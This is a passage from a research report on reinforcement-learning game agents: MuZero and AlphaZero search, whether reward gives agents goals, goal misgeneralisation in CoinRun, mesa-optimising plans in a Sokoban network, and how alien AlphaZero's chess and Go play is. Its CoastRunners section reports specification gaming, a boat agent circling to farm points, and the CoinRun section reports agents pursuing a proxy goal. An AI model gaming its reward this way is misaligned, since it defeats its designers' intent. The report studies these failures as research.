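The three terms in brackets measure errors in the reward, the value and the policy, and the policy target $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}$ again comes from the search's visit counts at that move. In board games the reward term drops out, because there is no reward until the end. Atari games give points along the way and can last half an hour, so their value target is the sum of the rewards over the next ten steps and the search's estimate of what will follow, with later rewards counting slightly less.

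This loss doesn't require a hidden state to resemble a board. In noughts and crosses, a hidden state could leave out several marks without increasing the loss, as long as MuZero still correctly predicted that O must block the corner and will lose anyway. MuZero learns how moves affect play, and it learns the rules only as far as those effects depend on them.

In Go, MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero while using less computation for each position it searched. Its model was trained using searches of about 0.1 seconds, but searches of up to 10 seconds improved its play as much as they improved that of AlphaZero, which used the exact rules. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations.

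MuZero's model is reliable mainly for play like MuZero's own. Experiments in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) show that it becomes less accurate for policies that differ from the one that generated its training data. The move priors seem to compensate by steering the search away from actions for which the model is inaccurate. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes MuZero as a loop in which planning and learning improve each other. The loop also limits what the model has to predict accurately, because the search mostly covers the kinds of moves that MuZero has played.

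*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) examined where search helps MuZero. In most of the environments tested, search helped mainly during training, by producing better policy targets and more informative games. Shallow searches often did as well as deep ones, and searching after training added little in unfamiliar situations. Search after training matters much more in full-size Go, where AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 2,000 points higher with it than without it. Even when a trained system plays almost as well without search, search may have made it much easier to train.

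### Reward without search

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this on Ms. Pac-Man. They kept MuZero's network and amount of training but replaced its training method with Q-learning, which involves no search. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows and the best estimated value at the next step. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and ended with a far lower score, level with R2D2, the leading system of that type. R2D2's published score was about 42,000, compared with about 243,000 for MuZero. MuZero learned an effective policy even with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

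Across all 57 Atari games, the advantage was much smaller. On a scale where 100% is the score of a human tester, MuZero's median was 2,041% and R2D2's was 1,921%. MuZero also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 and where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. Search amplifies the guidance from the learned value estimates, but those estimates provide no guidance if the system has never received a reward in training. Go avoids this problem because even random games have a winner.

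Policy-gradient learning, the multiply-by-$z$ rule that AlphaGo used, has a different weakness, because it can penalise a correct move for a later mistake. Suppose O correctly takes the centre in our example and later loses by failing to block. The rule changes the raw scores in proportion to $z$ times the difference between the move played and the priors. With $z = -1$, it pushes the top middle up by 0.5, the centre down by 0.7 and the corner up by 0.2. This lowers only the correct reply and gives the largest increase to the wrong move that the priors already favoured most. The search target would have raised the centre by 0.325 whatever happened later.

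Over enough games such errors cancel out, because playing in the centre really does lose less often. That can take many games. In Jang's example, two equally good players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because it found a single better move. Only one of the 30,000 moves is worth learning from, and the results don't show which one.

The usual remedy is to subtract the predicted value from the result, so that a move gets credit only if the game went better than expected. This removes much of the noise, but it still gives the policy no information about moves it didn't play, which a search can try before choosing. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues' search-based loop produced stronger play than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Their final program, which also started from nothing, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

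The Generals.io agent and Ataraxos showed that search is not the only way to turn results into expert play. With enough games, a learner can average out much of the noise. Search lets it learn more from each game, but requires a way to try out moves without playing them for real, and few enough moves at each step that the search can return to the promising ones. Policy-gradient methods need only a policy that acts and a reward at the end, which is one reason developers usually choose them for language models.

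## Whether reward gave these systems a goal

AlphaZero steers its games towards winning, but its designers wrote part of that aim into the program. The training reward is the number the training code assigns to a finished game and uses to adjust the weights. The search objective is the quantity the search uses to rank moves. A learned goal is an outcome the trained network's own computation steers towards. In ordinary play all three favour winning, so we can't tell them apart by watching games.

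We can separate them by imagining that we freeze a fully trained program's weights and reverse one part of the program, so that a loss counts as a win. The table shows what each system should then do, given its design.

| Part reversed | AlphaZero | MuZero | Network without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the training code | Plays to win, as before | Plays to win, as before | Plays as before |
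| Scoring of finished games inside the search | Plays to win until the search reaches finished games, then to lose | Has no such part | Has no such part |
| Value output of the network | Plays to lose until the search reaches finished games, then to win | Plays to lose | Plays as before |

Reversing the training reward changes nothing until training resumes, because a finished program doesn't use the reward. Changing the value also has no effect on the network without search, because it plays the move with the highest prior. In the two programs that search, reversing the value would only partly reverse their play in practice, because the move priors would still direct the search towards moves that used to be good.

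The middle row shows where the designers wrote "win" into AlphaZero. Its search uses the rules to score any finished game it reaches. In Go it seldom reaches one before the endgame, because a search of 1,600 simulations adds at most 1,600 positions to the tree and the end may be more than a hundred moves away. Until then the search ranks moves by the network's predictions. An untrained AlphaGo Zero has the same search and scoring rule, but it plays randomly. Learning therefore added nearly everything that connects an opening move with the final result.

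MuZero goes further. In board games, its search has no rule for recognising a win and ranks moves entirely by learned values. Its designers programmed it to choose moves the network rates highly, and training on game results made the network rate winning positions highly. Whether winning counts as MuZero's learned goal depends on whether we mean the network or the whole program, because the network's ratings are learned but the code that acts on them is hand-written.

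### Narrow wins and desperate moves

A program that receives +1 for any win and -1 for any loss gets no extra reward for winning by more. Suppose it is ahead near the end of a game of Go and has two moves to choose from. The safe move wins by half a point with probability 0.95, and the ambitious move wins by 20 points with probability 0.90. If either fails, the program loses by 10 points. The safe move has a value of 0.95 - 0.05, or 0.90, and the ambitious one 0.80, so the program chooses the safe move. If the reward were the margin in points, the safe move would be worth about zero and the ambitious one 17.

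*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) points out that programs of the AlphaGo family give up points in the endgame because they treat all winning final positions as equivalent. This is better evidence than narrow wins alone, because close results are common between equal players whatever they are aiming for. For example, one of the self-play games that Silver and colleagues describe, from the 70th hour of training, ended in a half-point win for White.

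Pasqualini and colleagues then changed the reward by training a version of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the score difference instead of the winner on a 9-by-9 board. After 1.4 million games against itself, it played 15 games against a strong amateur and lost 14. Several times it attacked from a balanced position instead of settling for a narrow win, and did so recklessly enough to lose. It also played two networks from SAI, a similar program trained on wins and losses. It won 48% of its games against the one rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against the one rated about 3,500.

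The program played in a different style when its reward was the final score instead of a win or loss. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the reward or the search was responsible, because the search also used the expected score in place of the winning probability. Other programs pursue both aims. KataGo's search, for example, maximises a combination of the winning probability and a function of the score.

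The same indifference produces strange moves in lost positions. Suppose a sound move has a value of -0.8 however the opponent replies. A trick move has a value of -1, a certain loss, against the one correct reply, but 0.8 against any other. If the search has so far sent eight of ten simulations through the correct reply, the trick's average is (-8 + 1.6)/10, or -0.64, so it looks better than the sound move. A longer search would concentrate on the correct reply and bring the average towards -1. The trick may also lose several points, but that doesn't reduce the reward of a program rewarded only for winning.

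AlphaGo appears to have played this way in its only loss to Lee Sedol. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that Lee's 78th move in the fourth game led the program into a mistake on move 79. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, said in posts reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* that the value network still put its chances at around 70% at that point, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, explained the odd moves by saying that when every reasonable move has a low probability of winning, the program turns to moves that reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one right answer. Counting only wins can explain this trait, but a lack of human data can't, because AlphaGo had started from human games.

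Both kinds of behaviour rule out some rival descriptions. For example, a program that steered towards territory or captured stones would not give them up when ahead. But neither behaviour shows which part of the system is responsible. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate the system's own search, so without search it would probably still play the same slack endgame moves by imitation alone.

### Is AlphaGo a consequentialist?

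In this debate, a consequentialist is a system that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. AlphaGo looks like a clear case, yet it is much stronger with its policy network, which proposes moves by recognising patterns, than without it. This has puzzled some readers of the AlphaGo paper, who wonder why a system that compares outcomes should also need pattern recognition.

It needs them because it can't compare every outcome. The program is a consequentialist with a limited budget.

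A harder dispute is about which outcomes these systems pursue. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, optimise for reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, which are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists without gaining any reason to press it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

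Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is also the only red object, training equally favours agents that reach red things and agents that seek reward.

Turner's essay dealt with policy-gradient methods, which don't plan. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the essay leaves out the most important cases, and that AlphaZero does optimise its reward. With enough time, its search would expand the whole game tree, score every ending by the rules and correct any error in the network's estimates. On this view the network is a cache, a store of results that the search would otherwise have to recompute. As further evidence, Gwern cites the behaviour just described, in which programs of this kind give up pieces or territory to make a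 win safer.

Turner replied that AlphaZero is no exception. He accepts that a system optimises reward if it mostly searches over explicit rewards. But AlphaZero mostly searches over learned estimates, so the whole system may steer towards something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger.

Part of this disagreement is about wording. Turner's test requires a choice between reward and the task, and Go has no situation where the two differ. The rule that decides who won also sets the reward, so no move earns +1 without winning. "It seeks reward" and "it seeks to win" therefore predict the same moves.

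The remaining factual question is how closely the learned values track winning. Gwern's argument from unlimited search is sound for noughts and crosses, where a full search would correct any mistaken value. In Go, no search comes close to complete, so training has to correct the values by comparing them with real results, and this works only for positions like those that self-play reaches. AlphaZero's results show that this was enough for superhuman play in normal games. They don't establish that its values would track winning in positions very different from those in its training, where Turner's caution is justified.

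Both sides could agree that AlphaZero compares outcomes. An agent with no hand-written search is a harder case for Gwern's side and a better test of Turner's, because any steering toward outcomes has to come from the learned network.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it from the pixels with a policy-gradient method. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

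The reward was correct, and the agents were still competent in the new levels. Their behaviour no longer matched the reward because following either of two rules, "get the coin" or "go right", had always earned the same points in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation.

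An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. That small difference may come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

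The failure depends heavily on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of these levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. In mazes, by contrast, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner when the researchers varied the cheese's position slightly, and it relied on location until they varied the position across quite a large region.

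It is less clear that "go right" is a goal in the sense of an outcome the agent steers towards. Like AlphaZero's network, the CoinRun agent's network outputs a policy and a value, but here the value is used only to train the policy, not to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the value output on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, whereas being at the end of the level raised the value sharply. They then made the end wall permeable. The value was highest just before the wall, so an agent steering by it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent passed through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. In the same training run, the value output had come to treat the end of the level as a proxy for the coin, while the policy had learned to move right.

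Running on past the end suggests a learned direction more than a desired destination. On the other hand, the agent kept to that direction by varying its jumps to suit levels it had never seen, which a memorised sequence of button presses could not do. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to draw the line. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

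The first sum is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the second is its probability if a mechanical rule $d$ produced it. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first sum is larger than the second and the true reward is low.

They computed both sums for a small grid with four possible moves. When the goal had moved and the policy went to its old location, the probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999. When the starting point had moved and a memorised route broke down, that probability was 0.0674. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so this method does not settle the CoinRun case. The method also uses only the policy's behaviour, not the network's internal workings. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate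 mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network contains a process that optimises for something.

Their other experiments show that a stand-in can take several forms. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Another was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned points for opening chests and each chest used up a key. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though in training they were only a means of opening chests.

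### The boat that never finished the race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the agent's behaviour matched the reward exactly, and the mistake was in the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The developers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

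This is specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The boat scored higher than it could have by finishing normally, whereas the CoinRun agent often missed the only reward available in its test levels.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a result. Such rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they come from changes in some measure of progress. If $\Phi(s)$ measures how far along the course the boat is in state $s$, and each move earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, then the rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. The boat's rewards don't cancel in this way, because three targets keep reappearing and reward it again on every lap.

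There is little evidence that the boat agent had a goal, though it is often the most vivid example of an alien goal in this debate. Nobody reports moving the targets or blocking the lagoon to see whether the agent would adapt. A habit of turning at the right speed in the right place would explain everything OpenAI describes. OpenAI also notes that an agent trained to imitate people would have tried to finish the course, because nearly all people do.

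### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers looking for a goal inside a network have to examine its computation as well as its behaviour. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

The agent in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a three-layer network that runs three times before each move and carries numbers over from one move to the next. Its training is model-free, meaning it is given no tree search or separate model of the game to look ahead with. It starts from random weights and has no human solutions to copy. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their version a reward of +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking one off and -0.1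 for every step.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They trained simple linear classifiers, or probes, to predict from the agent's internal numbers for each square whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and the agent replaced it with a longer one.

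A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's internal numbers to represent the long route. When they changed the agent's own planned path, it took the long way in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. When they changed the planned path of a box, the agent pushed it the long way in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. Random changes of the same size succeeded in at most about a third of cases on average.

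Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with each step. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers first held the agent still for six steps, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had evidently learned to give up a few tenths of a point for extra computation before a push that it could not undo and that could lose it the 10 points for finishing.

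*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers the mechanism. The network keeps a stack of grids, each the size of the board. In some of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction. Learned weights extend a route forwards from each box and backwards from each target, a few squares at a time. If a route hits a wall, the square gets a negative number, and the same weights spread that number back along the route, erasing the route. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

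Deleting what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers let it solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

The plans do not represent the reward exactly. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the values in the path channels don't depend on route length. The agent usually takes shorter routes because they link a box to its target sooner and so suppress competing routes first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. As in CoinRun, training produced a stand-in for the reward that matched it in ordinary levels, though here the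 difference is harmless.

The researchers conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, and that its existence settles whether an agent can be one. Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly the term is defined. In their 2024 paper, they looked for a process that generates several whole plans, evaluates each and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network has none. They later found a competition between pieces of routes. That is still enough for the network to have a goal as this report defines it, because the targets enter the computation as places for routes to end, the network discards routes that can't reach them, and altering a route changes what the agent does.

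*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, without its search. In tactical positions, information about later moves affected the network's choice of the next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers more than one line, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. So the network adds more than habit to AlphaZero-style search. Yet *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so a network may compute a good continuation and still choose another move. Leela's network also learned from a search that people had written, whereas the Sokoban agent had no search to imitate.

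### What reward built, and how far it reaches

The Sokoban agent is the clearest example of a goal that reward created from nothing. Its network began with random weights and had no player or planner to imitate, yet it developed machinery for getting boxes onto targets. In AlphaZero and MuZero, reward created the knowledge of what leads to a win, but people wrote the procedure that acts on it. The CoinRun agent acquired at least a flexible tendency to go right. A well-rewarded habit is enough to explain the boat's behavior.

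None of these goals extends beyond its game. AlphaGo Zero's value predicts the result of the current game, and no training target linked a move to the result of a later game. Training therefore did not favour moves that would lead to more games, weaker opponents or staying switched on. The network's inputs contain stones and the colour to move, so it cannot represent these things. The Sokoban agent's goal concerns the boxes and targets in the current level, and once it has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out.

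Even within a game, a system's skill can fail to carry over to larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last stage of the Sokoban network so that it could accept larger boards, and it then solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than ten squares in both directions. Its planning mechanism still worked on these new boards, but not well enough to solve most of them.

This training should produce narrow goals, since nothing outside the game affected the reward. But an observer could not have predicted from the reward alone which narrow goal the network would learn. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so the result depended on the network's own tendencies in learning.

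## How alien the play is

People can mean three things when they call a program's play alien. The moves may be improbable according to a model of human play. They may follow from ideas that no human concept captures. Or people may be unable to learn to play that way, however many examples they study. These properties don't always occur together. For example, a random move is improbable for an expert, but there is no idea behind it to express or learn.

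By all three measures, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero play more like humans than their reputation suggests. Starting from random weights, they learned much of what people already knew about Go and chess, and strong players could learn some of what was new. The programs differ most clearly from people in how they rank familiar ideas and in a type of blunder that strong human players would rarely make.

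### Move 37

The standard example of alien play is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. According to the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), commentators called the move beautiful and creative, and Lee took 15 minutes to reply. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and suggests that such play came from learning "with little or no reliance on human historic gameplay".

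That describes AlphaGo Zero, which came later. The program that played Lee had learned from human games first, and its search used move priors from the network trained to imitate people. The figure of 1 in 10,000 presumably came from that network. AlphaGo Zero could not have produced such an estimate, because its move priors were trained to imitate its own search.

AlphaGo's search could still choose a move with so low a prior. It ranked moves by $Q + U$, the same kind of score that AlphaGo Zero uses, and Silver and colleagues give the constant in $U$ as 5 for the version that beat Fan Hui. They later described the version that played Lee as similar in most regards, so these settings can at least illustrate what happened. Suppose that a conventional move has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.1, and that nearly all of the $N$ simulations so far have gone through it. An untried move with prior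 $P$ gets its first visit when

$$5P\sqrt{N} > 0.1 + \frac{5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For $P = 0.0001$, this takes about 50,000 simulations. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors, and a single processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second, so it should easily have been able to run 50,000 in one turn. The search may have needed far fewer, because the paper lists a setting of 0.67 for adjusting the network's probabilities before the search uses them. If this is an exponent, as the notation suggests, it would increase 0.0001 to roughly 0.001, and the first visit would come after about 1,200 simulations.

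From then on, the prior hardly matters. After 100,000 simulations, the unlikely move would need a value only about 0.016 higher than the conventional one to have received half the visits, a difference of less than one percentage point in the chance of winning. With this much search, a slight advantage would have been enough for move 37 to overcome its low prior, so it didn't need the very high value claimed in the blog post.

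The value came half from a network trained on self-play and half from fast playouts, whose moves imitated human ones. According to the post, the network must have rated the move highly. That is plausible but not certain, because the rules determine who wins a playout, so playouts of human-like moves can favour a first move that no human would have chosen. Either way, AlphaGo played the move even though the human data made it look unlikely.

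Ke Jie's famous remark about Go also concerns a program that started from human data. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the remark and adds that AlphaGo Zero went on to beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The remark is good evidence that reward and search took a program beyond human play, but it is no evidence that leaving out human data did so.

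A single improbable move is weak evidence of alien play. Most legal moves in a Go position are improbable because they are bad, and an untrained network playing at random makes such moves all the time.

### Agreement with professionals

A better test covers many positions and uses a strong player. Silver and colleagues measured how often a network's top-ranked move was the one a professional had played.

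| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

The human-trained network also has a higher published score of 60.4%, but it was measured on amateur games like those the network learned from, and the paper gives no score for the self-play network on those games.

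For networks of the same size, then, learning from human games raised the rate of matching professionals' moves by about five percentage points. The self-taught networks had never seen a human game, yet they picked the professional's move about half the time, compared with about 0.4% for a random choice among the 250 or so legal moves. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve because many positions have only one sensible move. The human-trained network also missed the professional's move 46% of the time, probably in large part because several moves were reasonable, so some of the self-taught networks' misses are weak evidence of alien play.

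The network trained for 40 days matched professionals' moves more often than the one trained for three days, so becoming stronger had evidently not taken it further from human play. Longer training may not explain the difference, because the 40-day network was also about twice as deep.

The self-taught networks were also better at predicting who would win these professional games. Their mean squared errors were 0.177 and 0.180, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. In the paper's text, the human-trained network is described as the better predictor, which contradicts the errors listed there.

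During the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero also discovered at least five of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. In this sequence, a player enters a corner that the opponent already holds. AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer a variation that professionals had not known.

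AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a partly human order. After three hours it chased captures greedily, as beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. The main exception was ladders, which people learn early but it learned late. The original AlphaGo did not have to discover ladders, because its designers gave it an input that marked the moves on which a ladder would work.

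### Chess concepts inside the network

Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so agreement on moves does not show that a program uses human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such concepts inside AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the value of each concept in each position. Many of the concepts came from the human-written evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish, and the researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activity of each layer of the network, at many points during AlphaZero's training.

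They measured success by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, $r^2$ was very low early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, although nobody had trained the network to output this. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the raw board, so the network was at least partly computing them.

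McGrath and colleagues also asked how much AlphaZero's value output depends on each type of piece. They approximated the value by

$$\hat v = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i d_i + b\Big)$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens. The fitted weights $w_i$ show what each piece is worth to AlphaZero. By 128,000 steps they were close to the values that beginners learn from books. When the researchers used broader concepts in place of piece counts, material became important first, and king safety, threats and the mobility of pieces followed.

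Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, gave a similar account before seeing these results. He read samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the program first got better at valuing material, then at keeping the king safe when material was unequal, and then at judging which attacks would succeed. A human expert could therefore describe in ordinary chess terms what a self-taught program was learning.

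The match is incomplete. Probes did poorly on several pawn concepts and found nothing for a few. The method may be at fault, because a probe can use only a small part of the network's activity, while information about pawns is spread over many squares. Some apparent differences between AlphaZero's and Stockfish's evaluations also came from how each system searches. In all 12 of the worst errors where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays out such exchanges before using the formula. AlphaZero's search doesn't do so reliably, so its network has to make up for that.

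A probe can find only concepts that someone has named in advance, and all of these positions came from human games. The study therefore shows that AlphaZero's network contains a good deal of human chess knowledge, but it can't show how much other knowledge the network contains.

AlphaZero's opening moves show both convergence with human play and the effects of chance. People widened their choice of first move over the centuries. Between 1400 and 1800 nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, and the variety in recorded games was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century it was equivalent to about 3.7. AlphaZero instead narrowed its choice from all 20 legal moves to the equivalent of seven or eight, though noise in its training games inflates that figure. It gave most weight to moves that people also favour.

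McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights and compared how each run replied to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Black's most traditional reply is a pawn move. The alternative, the Berlin defence, brings out a knight, and people long thought it slightly worse, until Kramnik made it fashionable. Two of the runs gave the Berlin about 90% probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Experts now consider the replies about equally good. Reward didn't favour either one, so each run's preference came down to chance, but people already knew both replies.

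### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were likely to involve something it had learned recently. For each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. Writing $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ for the network's activity at step $t$ of a chosen and a rejected line, they looked for the vector $v$ that solves

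$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

The vector $v$ represents something that the chosen line has more of at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps the vector simple. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

Most of these vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They gave examples of each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only those they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

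The same comparison gives a rough idea of how much in AlphaZero's games was new. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from its own games produced activity along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. In the layer that feeds the move priors, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. Schut and colleagues treat these counts as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and by that measure AlphaZero's games contained 3% to 5% more concepts than the human games. The counts don't show how much the two sets of concepts overlap, so the share of new concepts could be larger.

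Four grandmasters, Kramnik among them, took part in the teaching experiment. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
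| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. However, the numbers are small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The study describes no comparison group that practised on other positions, which would have helped rule this out. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

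The puzzles also show what was new in AlphaZero's play. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated to the same natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defence, so that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Strong players already know both pawn provocations and queen sacrifices. The new part was combining them, with a sacrifice that brought no immediate attack or win of material. In another position, AlphaZero planned to open lines on its own king's side of the board by advancing a pawn near the king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

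In general, Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero gave less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. It also switched more readily from one side of the board to the other. The researchers suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that limit the ideas they consider in a position.

Some of the differences between AlphaZero's play and human play probably have nothing to do with whether it learned from human games. Its training does not penalise slow wins, so it may take a long route where a tired human would simplify the game. It learned against an opponent as strong as itself, so its training did not reward setting traps that only a weaker player would fall into. A program that began with human games but had the same reward and opponent might play the same way in both respects.

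The experiment cannot show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable. The 97.6% also does not measure how much people cannot learn, because the filter tested a neural network rather than people, and many of the vectors probably fitted only a single position. One grandmaster also seems to have failed to learn a concept that had passed the filters, which involved accepting a loss of material in exchange for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected it in a similar puzzle afterwards, expecting the opponent to keep the extra material.

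### Human Go after 2016

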